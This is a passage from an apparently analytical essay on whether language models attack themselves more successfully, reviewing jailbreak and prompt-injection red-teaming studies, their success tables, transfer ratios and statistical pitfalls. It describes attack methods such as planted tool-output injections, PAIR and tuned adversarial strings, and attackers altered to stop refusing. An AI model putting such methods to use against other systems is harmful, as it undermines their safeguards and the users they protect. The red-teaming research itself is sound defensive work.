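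The remedy is to compare authors only on requests for which all of them produced a usable text, and to publish the refusal rates separately. If no such requests exist, as in this example, the experiment cannot measure the self-attack advantage. Counting refusals as failures would not fix the problem, because A would still contribute successes only on fraud and B only on weapons. $D$ would fall to 40 points but remain positive.

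### Judges

A judge's mistakes can change a success rate even when the target's behaviour is the same. If the judge recognises a share $h$ of real successes and wrongly counts a share $f$ of failures, the rate it reports will on average be

$$f+(h-f)\,s,$$

where $s$ is the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two targets that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, but makes different kinds of mistake on them, and so reports average rates of 60% and 46%.

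That 14-point error would ruin a comparison along a row, but it distorts $D$ much less. In this example $h-f$ is 0.6 for both targets, so the judge's errors shrink every true difference, and therefore $D$, to 60% of its real size without changing its sign. If the judge were better at separating successes from failures on one target than on the other, a difference in author strength could produce a false $D$.

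Judging mistakes that depend on the combination of author and target are more serious because they directly distort the self-attack results. A judge from the same family as model A would see an attack and a reply both written by A only when A attacks itself. If that familiarity made the judge more lenient or harsher, A would appear more or less vulnerable to its own attacks than it really is. This is plausible, since o3 judged some of its own attacks in the experiments by Kritz and colleagues.

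Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two targets. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results by Andriushchenko and colleagues for one jailbreak. With a rule-based judge, the jailbreak's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's accuracy separately for each target and each attack method. A study of self-attacks should measure it for each combination of attack-writing model and target.

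### The minimum sound design

A simple experiment can avoid these problems. Every author model receives the same instructions and test cases and writes the same number of texts for each case. The researchers finalize the texts before any target model replies to them, then send every text to every target, each time in a new session. They use the same settings and number of attempts for every pairing of author and target. As a baseline, they also send the unmodified requests to every target under the same conditions.

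The judge should be a fixed rule where the task allows one, and otherwise people or a model unrelated to those writing or receiving the attacks. The material given to the judge should not identify which models wrote the attack and the reply. People should check a sample of the judge's decisions for every combination of attack writer and target, including replies marked as harmless.

An experiment with a fixed set of texts tests whether a model's writing works especially well on that model. It leaves out attackers that adapt as they go, which may be the ones developers worry about most. To study those, researchers can also pair every author model with every target, but they need to run a separate search for each pair, with the same budget, and then test the finished texts again.

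Researchers should report $D$ in both points and log-odds, each with an interval. When the rates are near 50% and the cells are independent, the 95% interval on $D$ extends about 28 points in either direction with 50 test cases per cell. Narrowing that to 5 points takes roughly 1,500 cases per cell. Using the same cases in every cell usually narrows the interval, because hard and easy requests then affect all four rates together. Researchers can compute the interval by resampling the test cases many times, keeping each case's results together, and recalculating $D$ each time.

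Adding test cases reduces uncertainty only about the models in the matrix. A claim about language models in general needs many models from several developers, and its interval has to reflect how much $D$ varies across pairs of models.

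## When many models attack many models, does the self-pairing stand out?

Several research groups have run tests in which many models attack many others. They mostly wanted to know what makes a strong attacker or a robust target, but the same models often appear on both sides, so the tests also include self-attacks.

### Four Gemini models

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used their swarm of attacking agents to test four Gemini models against one another. Three are from the lighter Flash line (3.6, 3.7 and 3.8), and the fourth, Gemini 4 Argon, is the most capable.

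The test has 100 invented scenarios. In each one, the target model is an assistant with tools from two unrelated fields, such as tutoring and health tracking. The user asks for something that needs only the tutoring tools, for instance booking a lesson. The attacker plants text in the data that the last of these tools returns, and succeeds if the target then makes one particular call to a health tool, such as recording a blood pressure reading. Scoring follows a fixed rule that requires the right tool, exact numbers and almost exact wording, so there is no judge model that could favour its own family's writing.

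Kurakin and colleagues had the attacker try to trigger only harmless actions, because a diverted model may still recognise a dangerous action and decline it, which would make the model look more resistant to injection than it is. They also switched off Google's safety classifiers and external defences, so the results describe the models alone and not Google's products.

An attacking swarm has eight teams of two agents, and each agent may test up to 20 versions of its text on the target. That allows 320 tests in all, but the main comparison counts only successes within the first 150. Every pairing of attacker and target had its own search with the same budget, so self-attacks received no more feedback than other attacks. In the comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, self-attacks did receive more, because prompts had been tuned on one model and then copied to the other. The success rates come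 from the search itself, not from rerunning the finished texts, so they measure how often an attacker finds a text that works at least once.

The paper reports the share of scenarios in which the target resisted. The table below converts this to the attack success rate, which is 100% minus that share.

| Author model | Target: 3.6 Flash | Target: 3.7 Flash | Target: 3.8 Flash | Target: 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
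| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 21 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87 | 18 | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89 | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97 | 69 | 66 | 13 |

Argon was the best attacker against every target, and the only one of the four models that ever diverted Argon. It beat the next best attacker by 8 points on 3.6 Flash and by 39 points on each of the other two targets. Argon's success against itself in the last column is therefore due to its general strength as an attacker, and isn't strong evidence that a model is especially good at finding its own weak points.

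The target reading, which compares authors on one target, is therefore true of Argon, which was the most successful attacker against itself, but not of the three Flash models. 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash were each the least successful attacker against themselves. The author reading, which compares targets for one author, is true only of 3.6 Flash, and that is because all four authors did best against 3.6 Flash. Argon's attacks worked less well on Argon than on any other target.

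The cleanest comparison in the table is between 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, because they were equally strong attackers. Each averaged 32% against the four Gemini models and about 58% when three open models were added to the targets, so neither had a general lead that could hide a self-attack advantage. Each model did worse against itself than the other model did against it, by 4 points for 3.6 Flash and 3 points for 3.7 Flash. Together these gaps give a double difference of −7 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 15 points either way, so the result is compatible with no self-attack advantage, a modest advantage or a modest disadvantage.

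### What strength and weakness predict

The additive model from the previous section can be applied to the whole table. The predicted rate for a pairing is the author's average plus the target's average minus the overall average:

$$\hat{s}(i,j)=\bar{s}_{i\cdot}+\bar{s}_{\cdot j}-\bar{s}.$$

For 3.7 Flash attacking itself, that gives 32.0 + 34.5 − 40.4, or about 26%. Its actual rate was 18%, 8 points lower. Kurakin and colleagues published the rates but not this calculation. The results for the four self-attacks are below.

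| Model | Actual self-attack rate | Predicted from all four models | Gap | Predicted from Flash models only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 80.6 | +2.4 | 84.3 | −1.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18 | 26.1 | −8.1 | 21.0 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27 | 31.1 | −4.1 | 28.7 | −1.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 | 24.1 | −11.1 | | |
| Average | | | −5.2 | | −2.0 |

The self-attacks fell short of the predictions by 5.2 points on average, or by 2.0 points without Argon. With 100 scenarios per cell, and assuming the cells are independent, chance alone could move the Flash average by nearly 4 points either way, so the 2.0-point gap is within noise.

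The larger gap exceeds its margin of error of about 3 points, but most of the shortfall comes from Argon's column, where three of the four rates are zero, so it doesn't show that models resist their own attacks. The additive model predicts a success rate of about −5% for 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash against Argon. Real rates can't be negative, so those two cells sit above their predictions, and the fit compensates by predicting a higher rate for Argon's self-attack than was observed.

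Using log-odds would normally fix this, but here it requires replacing the zeros with some small number. Replacing each zero with 0.5% puts the self-attacks slightly above prediction, by 0.19 on the log-odds scale, while using 2% puts them slightly below. Both substitutes are reasonable, because even an attack with a true success rate of 2% would fairly often fail in all 100 scenarios. Argon's column therefore doesn't determine even the sign of the effect.

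A larger budget of tries would raise some of the lowest success rates. With all 320 tries, Argon's success rate against itself rose from 13% to 34%, while its rate rose from 69% to 94% against 3.7 Flash and from 66% to 90% against 3.8 Flash. The paper gives full-budget rates only for Argon as attacker, so we can't refit the model to them. Still, they show that the contrast between a self-attack and other attacks can depend substantially on how many tries the researchers count.

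The fit also slightly understates any real effect, because each self-attack helps determine the averages used to predict it. Comparing the Flash self-attacks directly with the six pairings of different Flash models avoids this problem and gives an average self-attack advantage of −3.0 points, with an interval of about −9 to +3. A large advantage among the three Flash models is therefore unlikely. However, these models are closely related. If Gemini models share whatever would make a model more vulnerable to its own text, attacks from the other Flash models would benefit too, and the self-attacks would not stand out.

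### Borrowed strategies and visible reasoning

It is also unclear how much of each attack text was the attacking model's own. Each team of agents started with a strategy from a shared collection of short descriptions and examples of attacks that had worked before. The researchers had built this collection by repeatedly attacking an older version of Gemini. Starting from the same material may have made the attackers' texts more alike, which could shrink a self-attack advantage.

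Kurakin and colleagues measured how much the collection mattered when 3.8 Flash was the target. The table gives success rates within 150 tries, in per cent.

| Author model | Prepared collection | Empty at first, growing with each success | Empty throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27 | 39 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66 | 95 | 65 |

The self-attack rate of 3.8 Flash ranged from 9% to 39%, even though the model, the target and the budget stayed the same. Without the prepared collection, Argon's success barely fell, while 3.8 Flash's fell by two thirds.

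This result fits poorly with the idea that a model has private knowledge of its own weak points. Such knowledge should help most when an attacker has only its own ideas to use, but that was the condition in which 3.8 Flash did worst against itself. However, Argon is so much more capable that its lead might hide a small advantage from self-knowledge, and the researchers didn't repeat the test with a sibling of similar strength. Without that comparison, it is impossible to say whether 9% is low or surprisingly good for an attacker of this ability.

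Another experiment comes closer to suggesting that a model has an advantage when attacking itself. These models write out their reasoning before they act, and attackers normally cannot see it. When the researchers showed 3.8 Flash the target's reasoning, its success rate rose from 89% to 91% against 3.6 Flash, from 30% to 32% against 3.7 Flash, from 0% to 8% against Argon, and from 27% to 39% against itself. The largest gain in percentage points was against itself.

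One possible explanation is that a model follows a chain of reasoning more easily if it would have reasoned the same way. But the gain of 12 points has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and the rise from zero to 8% against Argon is arguably more impressive. 3.8 Flash was the only attacker in this experiment, so the gain could also arise because its reasoning is more revealing than its siblings' to any attacker. Running the other three attackers with visible reasoning would distinguish between the two explanations.

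### Attackers from other developers

The four-by-four table contains only Google's models. Kurakin and colleagues also tested attacks from three models with public parameters (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) on the weakest and the strongest Gemini target. The success rates are again in per cent.

| Author model | Target: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Target: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.0 | 0.0 |
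| Kimi K3 | 91.0 | 3.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.4 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.0 | 13.0 |

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 diverted 3.6 Flash more often than its close relative 3.8 Flash did. The size of their lead is uncertain because 3.8 Flash's success rate against 3.6 Flash is 83% in this table and 89% in the earlier one, for what appears to be the same set-up. Kimi K3 led by 8 points and GLM-5.3 by about 6 if the rate was 83%, but by only 2 points and less than half a point if it was 89%. Some rates in this table also cannot come from exactly 100 scenarios counted once each, so the researchers may have repeated some scenarios or dropped others.

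All three outside models also attacked 3.6 Flash more successfully than it attacked itself (83%), although DeepSeek's lead was only 2 points. So a developer that tested 3.6 Flash only with a copy of itself would have found fewer failures than one that used a competitor's model.

General skill explains these results fairly well. Kurakin and colleagues compared the attackers' scores on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Argon scored 87.4%, GLM-5.3 54.4%, Kimi K3 32.2%, DeepSeek 24.7% and 3.8 Flash 22.3%. This ranking matches the ranking by success against 3.6 Flash in the table above, except that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which were almost level as prompt injectors, swap places. Against Argon, DeepSeek and 3.8 Flash also swap places, but neither succeeded more than 1% of the time. The researchers propose that skill at exploiting software goes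 with skill at prompt injection, but they leave a proper test to later work. They did not train any attacker to beat a particular target, so the differences in strength reflect abilities the models already had.

The outside attackers Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 sometimes succeeded against Argon, so their results provide another check on it. Argon beat Kimi K3 by 6 points when attacking 3.6 Flash and by about 10 points when attacking itself, which are leads of 1.2 and 1.5 in log-odds. If Argon were especially good at attacking itself, the second lead should be clearly larger than the first. It is slightly larger, but the difference is well within noise, and the comparison with GLM-5.3 gives much the same result.

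The Gemini attackers diverted the three outside models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek, in 91–99% of scenarios, which leaves almost no room for an advantage to appear. The paper also doesn't report how often these three models diverted themselves or one another. Without those rates, one can't compute the double difference across developers that would show whether Gemini models as a family are more vulnerable to Gemini's writing.

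### A self-attack has no capability gap

If strong models are strong attackers, a researcher might predict attack success from general ability without first estimating each attacker's strength from the matrix. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) tries this for jailbreaks across more than 500 attacker–target pairs, using methods in which a language model imitates a human tester. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell as the target became more capable relative to the attacker.

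The predictor is the capability gap, the difference between attacker and target on a general benchmark. For each target $t$, the paper fits a line on the log-odds scale:

$$\log\frac{s(a,t)}{1-s(a,t)}=b_t+k_t\,g(a,t).$$

Here $s(a,t)$ is the success rate of attacker $a$ against target $t$, and $g(a,t)$ is the capability gap, which is positive when the attacker is more capable than the target. The slope $k_t$ determines how quickly success rises with the gap, and the intercept $b_t$ is the predicted log-odds of success when attacker and target are equally capable. For a target with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 2, an equally capable attacker would succeed 50% of the time, an attacker one unit ahead 88%, and an attacker one unit behind 12%.

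This is similar to the additive model. If every target had the same slope, there would be one term for the attacker's strength and another for the target's weakness. With separate slopes, extra attacker ability can help more against some targets than others. That happened in the Gemini table, where replacing 3.8 Flash with Argon as attacker added 8 points against 3.6 Flash but 39 points against 3.7 Flash.

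In a self-attack, attacker and target have the same benchmark score, so the gap is zero and the prediction is the intercept. A self-attack advantage would appear as a positive residual, with the observed success rate above the line.

But a positive residual doesn't by itself show a self-pairing effect, because a model can be better at persuasion than its benchmark score suggests. Suppose the line predicts 50% and a model succeeds against itself 70% of the time, a residual of 0.85 in log-odds. If the same model also exceeds its predictions by 0.6 on average when it attacks other targets, only 0.25 can be attributed to the self-pairing, or about 6 points at this level. The self-pairing effect is therefore a model's residual against itself minus its average residual against everyone else. Calculating it takes the whole matrix again, so using the benchmark doesn't remove the need to test each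 author on several targets.

The baseline for judging a self-attack is also uncertain, because *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* gives two different values for it. The median intercept in the main text is −0.79, which corresponds to a 31% success rate between equally capable models. The intercepts listed by target in the appendix have a median of 1.23 for the same targets, which corresponds to 77%. A self-attack that succeeded 60% of the time would be well above the first baseline but below the second.

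Even a correct median would be a poor guide to any particular model. In the DeepMind study, the self-attacks all had a capability gap of zero, but their success rates were 83%, 18%, 27% and 13%. Those were prompt injections, not jailbreaks, but they show how much success rates can vary between models even when attacker and target are equally capable. The expected self-attack rate depends on the target's safeguards, so each target needs its own line and enough other attackers of similar ability to determine the line's height.

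The model also helps interpret the rise in self-attack rates that Kritz and colleagues saw over twelve months. If ability were all that mattered, those rates should have stayed level, because attacker and target improved together and the gap between them stayed at zero. A rise would have to mean that safeguards fell behind general ability, or that attacking skill grew faster than benchmark scores. For an attacker whose skills stay constant, such as a human tester, the gap widens with every new model.

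In this study's self-pairings, each model attacked a version of itself with somewhat different parameters. The researchers had altered the attacking models so that they would stop refusing to write jailbreaks, while the targets kept their safeguards. Scale AI had avoided this mismatch by persuading its attackers in conversation, which changed their context but not their parameters.

A self-attack advantage would probably survive the alteration if it came from habits of wording that the model picked up from its training data. If it depended on how the safeguards work, the alteration might remove what the attacking model was supposed to know about. A positive residual for self-attacks would therefore be informative, but the absence of one would be hard to interpret. The fitted lines have no separate term for self-attacks, so they provide only the baseline for such a test.

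### Eleven open models

Nathanson, Matuszek and Williams (2026), in *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment*, did not alter their attackers. They took eleven models with public parameters, from Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion parameters) to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (120 billion), and used each as both attacker and target. That makes 121 pairings, 11 of them self-attacks.

The attackers had up to five turns to get a harmful answer to each of 30 requests about disinformation, hacking and physical harm. The requests came from JailbreakBench, a standard collection. Three judge models rated the target's replies from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full cooperation), and the researchers averaged the ratings instead of counting successes.

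Replies tended to be more harmful when the attacker was larger relative to the target. The correlation between average harm and the logarithm of the size ratio was 0.51, and it stayed between 0.49 and 0.56 when the researchers left out one family of models at a time. Relative size therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation between pairings. In a self-attack the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so neither side has an advantage in size, just as neither has one in capability. The variation that size doesn't explain could still include an advantage for self-attacks.

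The researchers also looked for other sources of variation. The attacker's family explained the most, about 9% of the variation between individual runs. Relative size explained 5.5%, the choice between two sets of instructions for the attacker 3.3%, the target's family 3%, and the type of harm almost none. But the analysis includes no term for pairings in which attacker and target are the same model or come from the same family. Anyone analyzing the results by family would first have to decide which family NVIDIA's Nemotron belongs to, because the researchers list it as its own family when it attacks and as a Llama model when it is the target.

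Across these eleven models, average harm varied more between attackers than between targets (a variance of 0.180 against 0.097), so a comparison that held only the target fixed would have been most misleading here. The four Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Their averages ranged from 3% to 89% as targets but only from 32% to 61% as attackers, so a comparison that held only the author fixed would have been most misleading among them. Researchers therefore can't assume that either effect is small enough to ignore.

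Unaltered attackers have a different problem, since they may refuse. Nathanson and colleagues dropped 1,316 of 6,000 runs because the attacker refused to take part. Llama 3.1 8B refused 59% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B only 0.3%. With an average of about 50 runs per pairing, that refusal rate would leave around 20 runs of Llama attacking itself, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Some runs may have been missing even before the refusals were dropped, since 30 requests, two sets of instructions and 121 pairings make 7,260 runs rather than 6,000.

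The missing runs could also create a false advantage for self-attacks if a model agrees to write attacks mainly on topics where it is lenient as a target. Comparing only requests that both attack-writing models attempted would leave even fewer runs.

All three judges (Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b) were also contestants, so each rated its own replies. But they saw only the request and the target's replies, not the attacker's messages, so any bias a judge had towards its own replies would affect its scores as a target against every attacker and largely cancel out of the double difference. The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, may well make many random mistakes, and the study has no human ratings to measure them.

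The paper shows average harm scores for all 121 pairings in a colour map but doesn't compare the 11 self-attacks with the rest. The researchers could make that comparison without a new experiment by adding a self-pairing term to their existing analysis and giving each model, instead of each family, its own strength and weakness.

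## Do attacks tuned on one model work best on that model and its relatives?

In the Gemini matrix, each pairing of attacker and target had its own search, so every target helped shape the texts used against it. In most transfer studies, researchers instead tune an attack on one model, the source model, and then try the finished text on others. If the source model also wrote the text, and the text works best on that model, the model looks especially vulnerable to its own writing.

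### Tuning and authorship

The source advantage is the extra success an attack has on a model from being tuned on that model. It comes from the selection effect described earlier, so a search would produce it whether the first draft came from a person, another model or a random string of tokens.

The additive model can include this effect. For author $i$, source $k$ and target $j$,

$$s(i,k,j)=m+a_i+t_j+p_i\,[i=j]+q_k\,[k=j]+\varepsilon_{ikj},$$

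where $q_k$ is the source advantage and the other terms keep their meaning. When a model tunes its own attack on itself, author, source and target are the same. Both brackets then equal 1, and the experiment measures only the sum of $p$ and $q$. That sum can be large even if $p$ is zero.

Suppose that any text succeeds 40% of the time on any model, and that tuning it on a model raises its success rate on that model by 30 points. If models A and B each tune their texts on themselves, the texts succeed 70% of the time on their own author and 40% on the other model, so the double difference is +60 points. If each tunes its texts on the other model instead, the double difference is −60 points. The two average to zero, as they should, because authorship has no effect in this example. Researchers can separate the effect of authorship from that of tuning by having each author tune its texts on several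 models, but few experiments do this.

### Universal attacks that were not universal

The idea that tuned attacks work almost anywhere goes back to Zou and colleagues, who in 2023 tuned strings of tokens on small open models and found that they also worked on several commercial chatbots. They tuned each string on more than one model and on many requests at once, which favours strings that don't depend on the quirks of a single model. The strings worked much better on OpenAI's models than on Claude. Zou and colleagues suggested this was because Vicuna, one of the models they tuned on, had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so it may have been loosely related to OpenAI's models.

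In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Meade, Patel and Reddy tested tuned strings more widely, across thirteen open models, and found that transfer was poor and inconsistent. Strings often failed to transfer even between Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B, two sizes of the same Meta model. They also found that models trained on human preferences, as the Llama2 chat models were, resist such strings even when the search runs directly on them. A failure on Llama2-13B may therefore be due as much to that model's resistance as to poor transfer.

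No language model wrote the strings in either study, so the results are not evidence about authorship. But they show how large the advantage on the source model can be. If a string can fail on a close sibling of the model it was tuned on, a gap in attack success between a model and its sibling is not evidence that the model recognises or favours its own text.

### When attacks do better away from home

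Xu, Hu and colleagues measure portability with the transfer ratio, an attack's success rate on a new target divided by its rate on the source. A ratio of 1 means the attack succeeds equally often on both. An attack counts as successful if a judge finds that the reply fulfils the original harmful request. They built attacks on four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B) and tried them on three targets (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.2 3B).

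Ten of thirteen attack methods had average ratios below 1, as expected if attacks work best on the model they were tuned on. The other three had averages above 1, which seems to mean that their texts worked better on models they weren't made for. One is PAIR, in which a separate language model writes a jailbreak and revises it after each reply. The other two, Flip and DrAttack, rely mainly on rules that people designed.

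Those averages depend heavily on the averaging method. The table compares them with average success on the targets divided by average success on the sources. The source figures come from the survey's main results, assuming the transfer test started from the same rates.

| Method | Average on sources | Average on targets | Ratio of the averages | Reported average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 39.0% | 28.4% | 0.73 | 1.34 |
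| Flip | 43.9% | 22.9% | 0.52 | 1.32 |
| DrAttack | 26.1% | 11.4% | 0.44 | 2.62 |

All three methods were less successful on the new targets overall. Their average ratios exceed 1 because a ratio becomes very large when the source rate is close to zero. DrAttack succeeded 49.5% of the time on DeepSeek-V3 but 2.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If its texts had succeeded 11.4% of the time on the new targets regardless of their source, the ratio would be 0.23 for DeepSeek and about 4.6 for Claude, and the average over the four sources would be 1.46. A few more or fewer successes on Claude would change that average a lot.

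Xu, Hu and colleagues attribute the high ratios to robust sources and weaker targets. A text made against strong safeguards may fail there and still get past weaker ones. This explanation is sensible, and it means a ratio above 1 is compatible with a large source advantage. Suppose an untuned text succeeds 5% of the time on a robust source and 30% on a weak target, and tuning triples the source rate to 15% without affecting the target rate. The ratio is then 2, even though tuning helped only on the source.

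The ratio for Flip doesn't really measure the effect of tuning. The method needs no replies from the source model, so it has no search that could fit a text to one model.

The survey also distinguishes between how widely a method works and how widely the texts it produces work. It measures the first with a concentration index, the sum of the squares of each model's share of a method's total success. With ten models, the index is 0.10 if a method works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. When the researchers ran each method afresh on every model, all thirteen methods scored between 0.11 and 0.16, so none worked only on a few models. But GPTFuzzer, which mutates templates and keeps those that work, averaged 52% success when run afresh and about 8% when its texts were moved to new targets. The targets differed between the two tests, so the size of the drop is uncertain,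 but it shows that a method can work on most models while each text it produces works mainly on the model it was tuned on.

### One author and four sources

*VERA* (Lochab, Yan and colleagues, 2025) comes close to separating the model that writes an attack (the author) from the model whose replies guide the tuning (the source). In its main experiments, the author is always Vicuna-7B, fitted with a small set of trainable parameters. The author writes jailbreaks for a harmful request, a judge scores the replies of the source, which writes none of the attack text, and training makes high-scoring jailbreaks more likely. The search stops at the first success.

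The requests were the 400 harmful behaviours in HarmBench, and a classifier built on Llama2-13B labelled each reply as a success or failure. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of texts from four sources when used on new targets. For comparison, the last column gives the rates when the researchers tuned the attacker directly on each target.

| Target model | Source: Llama2-7B | Source: Llama2-13B | Source: GPT-3.5 | Source: Gemini Pro | Tuned on the target |
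|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | | 11.9 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| Llama2-13B | 39.5 | | 6.3 | 0.0 | 21.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 62.8 | 56.0 | 78.9 | 36.8 | 70.0 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 55.8 | 51.2 | 60.9 | 37.6 | 64.8 |
| Orca2-7B | 34.9 | 38.1 | 62.5 | 45.6 | 72.0 |
| R2D2 | 55.8 | 45.2 | 28.8 | 43.0 | 63.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.5 | 53.6 | | 35.2 | 53.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 41.9 | 46.4 | 55.5 | | 48.5 |

The last column isn't directly comparable to the others. Attacks succeeded against Llama2-7B on 10.8% of 400 requests, or 43, and every rate in the column for Llama2-7B as source is a whole number of texts out of 43. The rates in the column for Llama2-13B as source likewise match whole numbers out of 84. These two columns therefore probably include only texts that had already succeeded against their source model. The transfer ratio then depends on which source success rate is used as the divisor. For texts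 moved from Llama2-7B to Vicuna, it is 5.8 using the source's overall rate of 10.8% and 0.63 using the selected texts' rate of 100%.

Texts tuned on one Llama2 model did not work especially well on the other compared with unrelated targets. Those from Llama2-7B succeeded less often on Llama2-13B than on Vicuna, Baichuan2 or GPT-3.5. But tuning on a related model does seem to help when texts from different sources are compared on the same target. On Llama2-13B, 39.5% of the texts from Llama2-7B succeeded, compared with 6.3% of those from GPT-3.5 and none from Gemini Pro. The order was the same on Llama2-7B, at lower rates.

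The two Llama2 models seem to share something specific. If the texts that work on Llama2 were simply stronger, they should also do better on other models, but the texts from GPT-3.5 did best on Vicuna. The two models could share a weakness that the texts exploit, or they could both tend to comply with the same requests. Sending the unmodified requests would not fully distinguish between these explanations, because Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B complied with only 0.8% and 2.8% of them. A better test would use the same requests for every source.

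The table also contains slight evidence of an authorship effect. Vicuna wrote all the texts and was the most vulnerable target for three of the four sources. Orca 2 is a useful comparison because human-written jailbreaks succeeded about equally often on both models (39.0% on Vicuna and 39.2% on Orca 2). The transferred texts succeeded more often on Vicuna than on Orca 2 by 28 percentage points when the source was Llama2-7B, 18 when it was Llama2-13B and 16 when it was GPT-3.5, but less often by 9 points when it was Gemini Pro.

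Vicuna's relation to the sources may be part of the reason. Its developers built it on a Llama model and trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it is related to the sources in exactly the three cases where it did worse than Orca 2. But Orca 2 is also built on a Llama model and learned from the output of OpenAI's models, so this explanation is incomplete. The training method may also have contributed, because it rewards texts to which the original Vicuna assigns a high probability.

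When the researchers tuned the attacker directly on each model, though, Vicuna was no easier to attack than Orca 2 (70.0% against 72.0%). An authorship effect should appear there too. The hint is worth testing by having a different model write attacks against the same four sources and checking whether Vicuna still does worse than Orca 2.

### A source that nobody tuned on

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses "source" quite differently, to mean any model on which a given prompt injection succeeded. The benchmark tests injections against agents that use copies of six popular websites, including an email service and an online shop. The researchers assembled 630 combinations of task and injection from fixed components and tested all six models on the same set. An injection succeeds if the agent clicks a planted button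 or link, so scoring needs no judge model.

The table gives the percentage of each source's successful injections that also worked on each of the other models. The counts are calculated from the paper's rates and add up to its total of 948 successes.

| Source model | Successes | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Maverick | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
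| GPT-5 | 80 | | 90.0 | 78.8 | 81.2 | 88.8 | 73.8 | 82.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 56.7 | 77.9 | 72.1 | 68.3 | 76.9 | | 70.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 56.2 | | 71.9 | 69.5 | 83.6 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 171 | 38.0 | 52.0 | 67.3 | | 76.0 | 41.5 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 32.8 | 47.9 | | 59.9 | 76.0 | 39.1 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 26.0 | 39.2 | 53.5 | 47.6 | | 29.3 | 39.1 |

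Korgul and colleagues conclude that attacks which break the most robust model tend to break weaker ones too, while the reverse often fails. That is true of this collection, but the asymmetry comes from dividing the same overlap by different totals. For example, 71 injections succeeded against both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which is 88.8% of the 80 that succeeded against GPT-5 and 26.0% of the 273 that succeeded against DeepSeek-R1. This is why the averages in the last column fall steadily as the number of successes rises.

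A model isn't necessarily robust just because few attacks succeed against it. Only 17% of the injections worked on Llama 4 Maverick, and it has the second-highest average transfer, but it completed only 22% of ordinary tasks when there was no attack. It may often have failed before reaching the point where the injection could work.

By definition, each selected injection has a 100% success rate on its own source model. Putting those figures on the diagonal would give a double difference of 85 points for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 (200 minus 88.8 minus 26.0), even though neither model wrote any of the injections and nobody tuned them on either.

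The overlaps are larger than chance alone would produce. If the injections that worked on GPT-5 were a random sample of the 630, about 43% of them would also work on DeepSeek-R1, but 89% did. Some injections work better than others on every model. Buttons were used in 77 of the 80 injections that worked on GPT-5 and 191 of the 273 that worked on DeepSeek-R1. If about half of all the injections used buttons, the difference between button injections and the rest would by itself raise the expected overlap to nearly 60%.

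The benchmark also provides a small test of whether related models are vulnerable to the same attacks, since GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI. 65 injections worked on both models, about three times as many as expected if success on one model were independent of success on the other. For GPT-5 and Claude, the overlap was 72, more than four times as many as expected, and the ratio for GPT-5 and Llama 4 was also above four. Sharing a developer therefore did not make the overlap unusually large.

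### Similarity as a matter of degree

Family names are a rough guide to how similar two models are. For example, attacks evolved against one generation of Gemma worked far less often on other generations. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) measures the similarity between models instead of relying on family names.

The measurement uses representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it reads a text. The researchers fed 10,000 harmless instructions to each model and recorded its representation of each one at a layer about 80% of the way through the network. For every instruction they then found the 100 others with the closest representations. If $G_f$ is the set of all such neighbour links in one model and $G_{f'}$ the set in another, their similarity is

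$$m(f,f')=\frac{|G_f\cap G_{f'}|}{|G_f\cup G_{f'}|}.$$

If two models share an average of 50 of their 100 neighbours for each instruction, they have 150 different neighbours between them, so their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Two unrelated lists would share about one neighbour, and an exact copy would share all 100 and score 1. The measure works for models of different sizes because it compares neighbours instead of the numbers themselves. The instructions are harmless, so the measure doesn't directly show how the models refuse.

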